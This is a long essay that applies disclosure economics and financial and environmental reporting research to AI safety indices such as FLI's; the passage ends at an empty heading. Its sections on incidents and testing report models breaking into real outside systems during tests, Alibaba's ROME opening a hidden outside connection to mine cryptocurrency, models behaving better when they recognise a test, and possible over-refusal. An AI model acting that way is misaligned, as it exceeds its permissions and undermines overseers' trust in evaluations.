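*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In its best-known example, teachers who are paid according to pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

In a simple model of an AI company, each unit of effort on safety practice is worth 0.3 to the company even without an index, because it prevents accidents and keeps customers. Total effort *e* costs *e*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The company adds effort until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at 0.3 units of practice.

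An index now adds 0.6 for each unit of documentation and 0.1 for each unit of practice. The company already valued practice, so a unit of it is worth 0.4 in total, compared with 0.6 for documentation. If the same staff do both jobs, an hour costs the company the same either way, so it puts all their time into documentation. Documentation rises to 0.6, and practice falls from 0.3 to zero even though the index rewards it.

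If separate staff handle practice and documentation, more effort on one doesn't raise the cost of the other. The company then increases each until any more would cost more than the reward it brings. Practice rises to 0.4 and documentation to 0.6, so the index makes the company safer.

Most companies are probably somewhere in between. Let *k* measure how much doing one job raises the cost of the other. Total cost is then *p*²/2 + *d*²/2 + *kpd*, where *p* is practice and *d* is documentation. The company chooses *p* = (0.4 − 0.6*k*)/(1 − *k*²) if this is above zero.

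| Overlap between the two jobs (*k*) | Safety practice with the index |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (documentation makes practice easier) | 0.54 |
| 0 (separate costs) | 0.40 |
| 0.18 | 0.30, the same as without an index |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.67 or more | 0 |

With these numbers, the index improves practice only if the overlap is below about 0.18. The overlap can even be negative, because a company must decide which test results would stop a release before it can write them down, and it cannot honestly report a test it never ran.

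The little evidence on which case applies is mixed. At the company that was too busy to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the same people probably do both jobs. Z.ai told FLI that its safety centre has "10+" technical staff, who work on things like preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Answering a long survey and writing a framework would take up a larger share of that team's time than they would at a large company, which can hire policy writers.

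The size of the reward also matters. If all the index's rewards were half as large in the shared-staff case, documentation would be worth 0.3 a unit and practice 0.35, so the company would put all its effort into practice and do slightly more of it than it would without the index. Practice collapses only when the rewards exceed 60% of those in the original example. An index could therefore do some good while few people read it and become harmful once investors and regulators rely on it.

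Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do best to weaken the rewards for easily measured tasks, or even to pay a fixed wage. For a safety index, that would mean giving less credit for documents wherever writing them takes time from the safety work they describe.

### Why more readers can make a score less informative

Paperwork can also make a score harder to interpret. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider people who differ both in the quality observers care about and in their ability to game the measure of it. A student's test result, for example, depends on both academic ability and access to test preparation. If everyone gamed the measure equally, observers could subtract the same amount from every result, much as readers do in Kartik's model of inflated claims. But observers don't know how much each person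 gamed it, so they can't tell whether a high result reflects quality or gaming.

Frankel and Kartik show that when more depends on a measure, people tend to game it more, and the results increasingly reflect skill at gaming. A score can therefore become less useful to its existing readers when new readers start relying on it.

Suppose AI companies' safety levels follow a bell curve, and their skill at polishing documents follows an equally wide bell curve, independent of their safety. A company's index score is its safety level plus its polish. Polish equals the company's skill, times how much it cares about readers' opinion, times the weight readers put on the score. A weight of 1 means a reader raises her estimate of a company's safety by one point for every extra point on the index.

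| How much companies care | Weight that suits readers after companies have polished | Error | Best weight to announce and keep | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 32% | 0.59 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.42 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.33 | 56% |

The error is the average squared mistake, as a percentage of what it would be if readers ignored the index. At a care level of 1, readers who took the score at face value would have an error of 100%, so the index would not help them. Their error is much lower if they give the score a weight of 0.68, and lower still if they can commit to 0.59 before companies write their documents. At the lower weight, readers rely on the score slightly too little, but companies have less to gain from polishing their documents, so they do less of it.

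The commitment is hard to keep because, once the documents exist, a reader would want to go back to a higher weight, and companies that expect this will polish their documents more. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) gives this as a reason to have a scorer combine many features into one number and show readers only that number. The most accurate scoring rule in Ball's model gives some features less weight than a statistician would, to discourage companies from distorting them, and gives others more weight so that the score is still right on average.

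This argument suggests that an AI safety index should give little weight to signatures and general policies, and more to evidence that companies find hard to influence. How much companies differ in their ability to game an item matters most. If every company can sign a pledge equally easily, all of them will sign, and the item becomes useless but does little harm. An indicator that rewards long, well-organised documents can mislead reviewers more, because some companies employ far better writers than others.

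FLI has no such rule. Its reviewers choose their own weights, and at least one dismissed signed commitments. But reviewers can change their weights between editions, so companies cannot be sure that polishing will fail. Ball's other recommendation, to publish only the total, would make an index hard to trust, because outsiders could not check the grades against the evidence. FLI publishes its grading sheets, and most readers would probably prefer that to a slightly more accurate score they cannot audit.

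### Companies that report their own break-ins

Disclosures in the summer of 2026 created a hard case for any index that counts incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

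These disclosures came after FLI stopped collecting evidence for its July index on 3 June, so FLI will have to grade them in its next edition. FLI's indicator on major incidents covers whether a company's AI caused harm, whether the company disclosed this openly and whether it fixed the problem. A self-reported break-in therefore counts against a company on the first criterion and can count in its favour on the other two.

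An incident at Alibaba suggests how reviewers balance these. During a training run, an Alibaba model called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and the researchers described the incident in a paper. FLI's reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it". The company received a C- for Current Harms, its best grade in any domain, although good benchmark results also helped.

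Reporting an incident could still lower a company's expected grade. Suppose reviewers take off a full point when a journalist uncovers an incident, and 0.4 points when the company reports and fixes it. A company that cares only about its grade will report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 40%. A break-in at another company leaves traces on the victim's computers, so exposure may be fairly likely. If a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network, as ROME mostly did, exposure may be much less likely.

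FLI's index offsets some of this penalty with a separate indicator, under Information Sharing, for companies' record of reporting serious incidents. If reviewers weight indicators equally, losing one letter grade on the incident indicator, which is one of nine in its domain, lowers the overall score by 0.019. Gaining one letter grade on the reporting indicator, which is one of ten, raises it by 0.017. The two nearly cancel, so disclosing an incident does not clearly hurt a company's score. This depends on whether reviewers who read about an incident in one domain also reward its disclosure in the other.

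A simple count of incidents would be much worse, because companies that test more find more. Suppose one company runs 1,000 cybersecurity tests and reports four break-ins, while another runs ten tests and reports none. The first company has a break-in rate of 0.4%. The second company's true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but it looks better on a list of incidents. An index could fix this by asking every company how many such tests it ran and how many ended in a break-in, and by treating a refusal to answer as worse than a few reported break-ins.

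### What a published record makes possible

There is a good argument for scoring documents even if they take companies little effort to write, because a published promise gives outsiders something to compare with later behaviour. FLI could trace Google DeepMind's retreat from its pledge to pause development because the old versions of its framework were public. In the first version, the company wrote that "we would put on hold further deployment or development" if safeguards fell behind. In the second, it wrote that a response "may involve" doing so, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. Meta also replaced its framework's instruction to stop when a model reached the highest risk level with one to "develop with mitigations".

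DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety frameworks, so nobody can accuse them of weakening one. If an index gave no credit for publishing a framework, other companies would still have a reason to copy them.

The size of the penalty for withdrawing a promise also matters. If there were no penalty, a company could publish an ambitious pledge, get credit for it and weaken it when it became inconvenient. But few companies would make promises if withdrawing one left them with a lower grade than never making any. The July grades are between these extremes but closer to the lenient one. Reviewers criticised Google DeepMind and Meta for backsliding but still gave them a C and a C-, well above the F that DeepSeek and Mistral received.

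FLI also lowers a company's grades for bad conduct, whatever frameworks it has published or commitments it has signed. xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.87 out of 1 on one set of safety benchmarks, and Grok did better on another. But reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for Current Harms and xAI an F, largely because of the sexual images that people had made with Grok. Meta got a D- in the same domain after a New Mexico jury found that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million.

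These corrections work best once harm is publicly visible. They do less about the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address, such as a model that could help build biological weapons, because the first clear evidence that a company had neglected its safeguards might be a disaster.

### Indices that test the models themselves

An index can avoid many of these problems by testing models directly. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a Safety Index (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones. The index combines four public test sets with one the company built to check whether common tricks can get around the refusals.

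Artificial Analysis gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, but it counts both, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. In FLI's index, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the highest score of the eight models tested on AIR-Bench (0.94), which measures how often a model refuses inappropriate requests. It had the lowest score on XSTest (0.46), which also checks that a model remains helpful. Its high AIR-Bench score may therefore come partly from refusing too readily.

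The testers also try to copy what a determined misuser could do. They test proprietary models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the company has added. They run open-weight models on their own machines without separate safety filters, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. This matches the risk Artificial Analysis wants to measure, though companies that publish their weights may find it unfair.

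A company cannot raise its score on an index based on test results by signing a pledge or writing a longer framework. It can still train its models on questions like those in the public tests, which might improve refusals in general or only on familiar wording. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Google DeepMind's staff read test transcripts for signs of this, and an outside group, Apollo Research, looked for it in Meta's Muse Spark. The multitask problem also applies here. If an index rewards refusals, a company has reason to move safety staff towards them and away from problems that the tests miss.

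Artificial Analysis chose to begin its tests with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation, and postponed others, including deception, flattery of users, model theft and harmful use of software tools. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved models using tools in the course of a task, not answering a forbidden question, so a high refusal score would be little help in judging the risk of another.

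A different tracker has started to cover how models behave as autonomous agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences between leading models, with open-weight models doing worst.

Testers also need access to the models. FLI had no results for Meta's Muse Spark on any of its four safety benchmarks, so nearly half the indicators in Meta's Current Harms domain were empty. Testers have no access to models that a company uses only internally, although its staff may rely on them for months before release. As with Mistral's open weights, testing a model reveals little about how its developer is run. That information has to come from the company's documents, people inside it or an inspector with access.

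## Evidence from financial reporting, where claims are checked later

Investors, like index reviewers, judge companies largely from documents that the companies write, but investors can soon check many of the claims against results. For example, if a manager forecasts in March that his company will earn $2 a share that year, the company must publish its audited earnings the following winter. Investors then know how far off the forecast was, and they can sue if the manager lied. Voluntary disclosure should therefore work at least as well in financial reporting as anywhere else.

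The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to ban forecasts from official filings because it thought market forces could not make managers forecast truthfully, according to *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2005). It reversed the ban in 1973 because investors wanted the information. In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided that companies label them as forecasts and add meaningful warnings. Critics called this a "license to lie".

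Rogers and Stocken found that managers with something to gain from a biased forecast, such as those trading their own company's shares, were more willing to issue one when investors would have had trouble detecting the bias. This fits Kartik's model, in which companies exaggerate more when they have less to lose by lying.

### Good news needs numbers

In *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003) sorted the statements managers make alongside their forecasts into qualitative "soft talk" and forward-looking statements that investors can verify later. For example, enthusiasm about a new product line would be soft talk, while a sales forecast can be compared with actual sales.

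Managers were about equally likely to add soft talk to good-news and bad-news forecasts, but they were more likely to add verifiable statements to good-news ones. Share prices reacted to bad-news forecasts regardless of what managers added, but to good-news forecasts only when managers had added verifiable statements.

Cheap-talk theory predicts much of how investors respond to managers' forecasts. Managers have little reason to invent bad news, so investors believe it without support. Any manager would like to announce good news, so investors look for details that could expose a false announcement. A manager who forecasts sales and the number of new shops as well as earnings gives them three figures to check instead of one. Investors' responses do not prove that verifiable statements by themselves make a forecast credible, because managers with better-founded good news may be the ones able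 to add them. Investors can use the statements as a signal in either case.

Skinner had found a similar habit in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), which covered 93 NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. Companies usually gave good news as a figure or a range for annual earnings per share, and bad news as a qualitative remark about the current quarter. Similarly, most AI companies publish test scores for what their models can do, but few publish measurements of how well their safeguards work.

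In *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?*, a review of the research, Miller (2009) concluded that investors value precise forecasts with numerical support from managers who have often been accurate. Miller also warned that most of this evidence comes from companies that chose to forecast, so it may not apply to those that don't.

### Bad news that arrives late

Outsiders can't see when a manager learns something, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for signs of delay in share prices. Suppose a piece of good news and a piece of bad news each change a company's value by 10%. If the manager lets the good news leak early, the price may rise by 6% before the announcement and only about 4% after it. If he withholds the bad news, the whole 10% fall comes when he announces it.

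"Do Managers Withhold Bad News?" (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) examined announcements of dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and found that stock prices moved more on bad news than on good. It concluded that managers on average delay bad news. The inference is indirect, because a larger fall could also mean that the bad news was more serious or that investors react more strongly to losses.

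Dye's explanation is that companies can stay silent because readers can't tell whether they have evidence. In the middle of a quarter, for example, investors don't know whether a manager has seen poor sales figures, so he can keep quiet without investors concluding that he has.

The threat of lawsuits shortens the delay in some cases. Skinner found that companies warned investors before about a quarter of large negative earnings surprises, and before fewer than a tenth of other earnings announcements. He attributed the warnings partly to managers' fear that shareholders would sue them for hiding the news.

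The next earnings report limits how long a manager can wait to disclose bad news. An AI company that finds a weakness in its own safeguards usually has no such deadline, unless a law or its own policy sets one, so it can wait until the model is obsolete to disclose the weakness.

### What a disclosure score predicted

*Disclosure Level and the Cost of Equity Capital* (Botosan, 1997) scored the voluntary information in the 1990 annual reports of 122 manufacturing companies, in roughly the way the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies. It then compared the scores with each company's cost of equity, the yearly return that investors require for holding its shares.

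Botosan found that, among companies few analysts followed, one extra point on the disclosure score was associated with a cost of equity about 0.28 percentage points lower, after allowing for company size and market risk. For a company expected to pay $12 a share every year forever, a drop in the return investors require from 12% to 11.72% would raise the value of a share from $100 to about $102.40. Botosan found no relationship among companies with many analysts, perhaps because analysts pass on information that never appears in an annual report.

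The score therefore predicted how investors treated a company, but Botosan did not test whether high-scoring companies were better run. An AI safety index could likewise predict which companies regulators and customers trust without predicting which of them are safe. If the pattern carries over to AI companies, the documents an index scores should also matter more for a company like Z.ai than for OpenAI, which journalists and researchers watch closely.

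*Cross-Sectional Determinants of Analyst Ratings of Corporate Disclosures* (Lang and Lundholm, 1993) found that financial analysts gave higher disclosure ratings to companies that were larger, performing well, or issuing securities. The link with performance may mean that disclosure scores reflect how well a company is doing, but it would also appear if companies disclosed selectively, sharing more when the news was good. The link with issuing securities suggests that companies disclose more when they need money, so it helps to know whether a company was issuing securities when its score rose.

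### Which safety claims meet a result

The table applies the comparison to claims that AI companies make or might make.

| Claim | What could contradict it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Our safeguards block known jailbreaks | Outsiders who find one that still works | Often soon after release |
| We will publish a risk report every six months | A missed date | Within six months |
| Our next model will be much more capable | The model's test results | At release |
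| AI has doubled the speed of our progress | The trend in test results, in part | After a year or more |
| Our model does not significantly help people make biological weapons | An attack traced to the model | Perhaps never |
| We would pause if every other developer did | A refusal once the others had agreed | Only if the others agree |
| Safety is our first priority | Nothing in particular | Never |

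Claims near the top of the table resemble earnings forecasts, although some concern matters that the company controls. Managers seem to like claims about things they control. In *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements*, Bozanic, Roulstone and Van Buskirk (2018) studied projections that are not about earnings or contain no numbers. They concluded that managers value control over these statements more than they fear that someone will verify them. An AI company can likewise confidently promise a report because it decides whether to write one. Keeping that promise shows that the company delivers reports on time, which is weak evidence about its models.

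The claim about biological weapons matters most, and years without a catastrophe do little to test it. If half of AI companies are careful and run a 0.2% risk of causing a catastrophe each year, while the careless half run a 2% risk, then after a company goes five years without causing one, an observer can be only 52% sure that it is careful. An investor can learn much more from a few forecasts. If half of all managers are honest and meet nine forecasts in ten, while the rest exaggerate and meet half of theirs, then after a manager meets four forecasts in a row, the investor can be 91% sure that the manager is honest.

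### Two disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus

Companies must file a registration statement with the SEC before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its November listing, contained both financial and safety claims, but its financial statements ran only to the end of June. Some commentators accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed two days later in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that 26 days after the end of the quarter was too soon to have full statements ready. He expected them in the next amendment.

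Anthropic's third-quarter figures appeared on 2 November, after a week of silence that everyone knew would end at about that time. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

The safety claim concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must be likely to speed up further. In its 2 November amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, it announced that it had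 met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Companies have a good reason to act on expectations, because waiting for proof would delay their safeguards. The filing describes much of the evidence as coming from "lagging indicators", and by the time test scores rise faster, the research that caused the rise is over. But a determination based on expectations is much harder for outsiders to test. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the filing does not identify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or the date. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

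The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research.

Later results would settle only part of the claim. If Anthropic's models improve quickly over the next year, outsiders will see it in test scores, but they will not see how fast the models would have improved without AI's help, which is the pace the policy measures the doubling against. Staff and computing power also grow, and either could explain faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had wide access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July.

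It is also unclear whether the announcement was good or bad news. A regulator could read it as a warning that AI research may be outrunning human control. Mowshowitz read the October filing as describing a business plan built on AI that improves AI, in which Anthropic loses to its rivals if it fails. An investor who agreed with him would welcome the announcement. So the rule that readers can trust bad news, because companies have no reason to invent it, does not help much here.

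Anthropic could have made the claim easier to test by following Miller's advice to managers. He recommends that they make forecasts over several time horizons, precise for the near future and looser for later, and explain any differences from the results. An AI company could publish the range of scores it expects on named tests within six and twelve months, then explain any results outside that range. Anthropic may object that such forecasts would help competitors.

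### What investors can sue over

The SEC does not vouch for any of this. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The law relies on liability instead. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under a registration statement can sue if it misstated an important fact, or left out a fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

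The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company's base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each. If the shares fell $10 below that price because of a false statement, the loss would be as much as $9.8 billion. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the 1995 protection for forecasts, although courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings.

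This liability also covers statements of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be false if the company does not hold it, and misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. A company could therefore be liable for announcing an expectation that its own forecasts contradicted, but an expectation is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong.

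Courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a risk. A federal appeals court allowed such a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. A change in Anthropic's filing fits this rule. The October version warned that the company "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. The November versions added that this had already happened. Whatever prompted the change, investors learned something unflattering that they had not known a week earlier.

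Warnings can still become routine, because they protect the company that writes them. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that the filing mentions an "existential risk to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly. Any company in Anthropic's position would have legal reasons to include a sentence like this, so readers can learn little from it about how worried the company is.

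Liability also depends on investors losing money. If a company overstated its safety and its shares kept rising, its shareholders would have no loss to recover. Members of the public whom its models endangered could not sue under Section 11.

### Why vague safety claims go unpunished

American courts dismiss many lawsuits over vague corporate optimism because they consider it "puffery", meaning talk so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer whose shares had fallen after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. They cited the company's general statements about integrity and legal compliance. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because it found those statements too generic to rely on.

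Specific claims about safety can have consequences. In 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that Massey had misled them about its safety record, including its reported injury rates, which can be checked against a mine's own records. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later settled for $265 million.

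Some evidence supports the puffery doctrine, under which courts treat some claims as too vague to deceive investors. Hutton and colleagues found that soft talk did not make good news credible to investors. But the doctrine assumes that readers give vague claims no weight, and reviewers of an AI safety index sometimes count such claims toward a company's grade, as with signatures on general commitments.

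The law then gives companies a reason to prefer safety talk. Suppose publishing a specific safety statistic would bring a company 10 points of reputation and a 5% risk of a lawsuit that would do 100 points of damage, for an average gain of 5 points. If a vague sentence about its commitment to safety brings 6 points and no legal risk, the company will publish the sentence. If reviewers give the sentence only 2 points, it will publish the statistic.

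## Evidence from environmental reporting, where ratings read disclosures

Investors can check a profit forecast within a year, but a company's claim to be green may never face a comparable test. Most of the largest companies in rich countries publish environmental or sustainability reports. Where no law sets the contents, each company decides what to include, and often nobody checks the report. Rating firms then grade the companies, partly from these reports, and sell the grades to investors as environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores.

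Environmental ratings based on company disclosures are very similar to AI safety indices, but they are easier to study. For some kinds of pollution, governments hold records that companies did not write for publicity, so researchers can compare what companies said with what they emitted.

### Power companies that reported cuts while emissions rose

A 1992 law led the US Department of Energy to set up a registry where companies could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the cuts that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions grew, and the utilities that stayed out cut their emissions.

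The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) describes an earlier version of the study. Kim and Lyon used the detailed fuel records that utilities must file with a separate federal agency. They examined 550 registry reports over eight years, and in 323 of them (59%) the utility's emissions had gone up.

Lyon said the problem was "not that companies are lying". The registry's rules let a utility report on a single project instead of the whole company, and measure its cut from any year between 1987 and 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical level. Suppose a utility emits 10 million tonnes a year. It upgrades one plant, which saves 0.2 million tonnes, but burns more coal elsewhere to meet growing demand, which adds 0.5 million. It can truthfully report a cut of 0.2 million tonnes although its total has risen to 10.3 million. If it can argue that it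 would have emitted 11 million tonnes without its efforts, it can report a cut of 0.7 million instead.

AI companies make similar choices when they report how well a safeguard works on one product, or judge a model's risk against what competitors have already released. The comparison with competitors rests on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, which outsiders can't check against a record.

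The participants' emissions may have risen for reasons other than carelessness, since they tended to be large utilities and, according to the earlier version of the study, faced growing demand. Joining the registry had no significant effect on their carbon intensity, the carbon emitted per unit of output. The safest conclusion is that outsiders could infer nothing good about a utility's emissions from its joining. A rating firm that gave points for joining would have favoured companies with growing emissions over companies with shrinking ones.

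The Department of Energy tightened its voluntary greenhouse gas reporting rules in 2006 and required companywide figures. In 2025 it proposed to rescind the rules on certification and independent verification. Lewis (2025), in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, supported the proposal on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group. He pointed out that the 2006 rules were designed to let companies earn credits in a future emissions-trading scheme. Congress never created a national scheme, so companies had no buyers for verified cuts. Verification may be hard to sustain when nobody pays more for verified claims.

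### Do cleaner companies disclose more?

Economists who accept the unraveling argument expect cleaner companies to disclose more, because they can prove their good performance. Some sociologists and accounting researchers expect the dirtiest companies to write the most about the environment, because companies write to defend their reputations and the dirtiest face the most criticism.

Jorgensen and Soderstrom (2007) summarise a 2002 study by Patten, which found that American companies with worse environmental performance disclosed more. By contrast, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, studied 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries and found that those with better environmental performance disclosed more.

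Clarkson and colleagues looked only at voluntary disclosures and built a new scheme to score them. The scheme separates "hard" disclosures, such as emissions figures, which a polluting company could not easily imitate, from "soft" ones, such as a general statement of commitment, which any company could write. Separating them can reverse a result, as an example with two invented companies shows.

| Company | Hard disclosures | Soft disclosures | Total |
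|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Dirtier | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Researchers reading the same reports would conclude that the dirtier company is more open if they counted every disclosure, but that the cleaner company is more open if they counted only hard disclosures.

Clarkson and colleagues also found patterns that the economists' theory could not explain. According to the Rotman School of Management's *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, companies that disclosed after bad press tended to add soft information that is hard to verify, and they did not necessarily improve their environmental performance. The two theories may therefore explain different parts of the same report.

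*The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a critical review of this research, links the contradictory findings to inconsistent ways of measuring companies' environmental performance. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) reports that companies with the most advanced reporting and environmental management practices also tended to release more toxic chemicals and break environmental rules more often, which should worry anyone who scores companies on their documents.

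About 69% of the Future of Life Institute's overall score is based on statements and documents. Its indicators do not separate hard from soft content as Clarkson and colleagues did, although a single safety framework can contain both.

### Which facts companies leave out

Counting disclosures also doesn't show how important the missing ones are. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, an early draft, Marquis and Toffel measured this for 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They bought data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the damage done by each pollutant a company emits.

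Their measure is the share of relevant indicators that a company publishes minus the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators cover. In their example, a railway emits 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the damage, because the five it left out, perhaps including methane and ammonia, cause the rest. The railway scores 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A steel company that published only its greenhouse gas emissions would get a negative score, because it would be revealing little besides its most harmful item.

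Marquis and Toffel expected companies that do more environmental damage to disclose less selectively, because campaigners and regulators watch them more closely. As expected, a company one standard deviation worse on environmental damage scored about 0.1 lower on selectivity, nearly half a standard deviation of that measure. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) summarises the published version, which covers 2005 to 2008. The effect was stronger in countries with many environmental groups and strong civil liberties.

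In the draft, the number of environmental groups and the strength of civil liberties made a difference only for companies that did more damage. This fits the idea that activists concentrate on likely offenders, which Lyon and Maxwell also assumed in a model of companies that risk an audit by campaigners.

Scrutiny may be only part of the explanation. Greenhouse gases make up most of the damage in industries such as steel and cement, and many companies in those industries publish their emissions because of climate policy. These companies would look both damaging and candid on this measure even without scrutiny. Marquis and Toffel controlled for industry and for climate treaties, which should remove some of this effect. Trucost also estimates much of the damage from a company's revenue in each industry, so "worse performance" partly means selling more of a dirty product.

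Average scores were below zero both for companies listed on a foreign stock exchange (−0.106) and for the others (−0.051). The typical company therefore disclosed its more damaging indicators slightly more readily than its trivial ones, which is less cynical than the word "greenwashing" suggests.

Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, studied American companies listed on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange and proposed a different explanation for what poor performers reveal. They argue that these companies face pressure to disclose but want to avoid financial harm, so what they disclose depends on whether the information matters to investors. A publicly traded AI company could face the same conflict over a dangerous test result.

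### Vague promises about the climate

Researchers have also studied climate pledges, the closest parallel to safety talk. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international group, issued recommendations in 2017 on what companies should tell investors about climate risk. Companies could publicly support them without having to follow them, much as AI companies signed voluntary commitments in Seoul.

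Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find climate information in annual reports. They applied it to more than 800 companies that supported the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of reports devoted to the recommended information rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase concerned governance and risk management, which companies can describe in general terms. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote little about strategy or metrics and targets, which investors need to judge a company's exposure to climate risk. Bingler and colleagues suspect that many supporters had rearranged information they already published.

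A larger study, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), used the same kind of model to find climate commitments in the annual reports of about 1,500 large companies and classify each as specific or vague. For example, "we will cut emissions by 30% between 2019 and 2030" is specific, and "we are committed to a greener future" is vague. The cheap talk index is the share of a company's commitments that are vague, so a company with 12 vague commitments out of 20 scores 0.6.

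Bingler and colleagues presented results from 14,584 reports for 2010 to 2020, after accounting for differences between countries, sectors and years:

- Companies that supported the TCFD had a vague share 3.5 to 4 points higher than other companies.
- Companies that Climate Action 100+, a group of large investors, had singled out for pressure had a vague share 4 to 6 points lower.
- Companies that announced targets verified by an outside body, the Science Based Targets initiative, showed no significant difference.

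Only pressure from investors was associated with plainer promises, while support for a voluntary disclosure standard was associated with vaguer ones. This doesn't show that the standard made companies vaguer, since those that were already vague might have been quicker to sign up. Still, an index would reward signing mainly to recognize companies that write more precisely, and signing did not identify them.

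The link between vague promises and emissions is less certain. Over the whole period, companies with vaguer commitments did not increase their emissions significantly more than others. They did between 2017 and 2020, but this result was reliable only when the researchers included emissions by suppliers and customers as well as the companies' own.

The index measures vagueness, not honesty, so a company that made a precise promise and broke it would score zero, the best possible result. Companies may also learn to write for the software. Bingler and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies adjust their wording when they expect algorithms to read it. If AI safety indices began to score precision automatically, companies could add dates and numbers to promises that remained easy to withdraw.

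Newer language models can detect more than vagueness. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) describes methods that capture a report's tone and how ambitious its targets are, which measures such as report length and keyword counts miss.

### Evidence that talk can predict action

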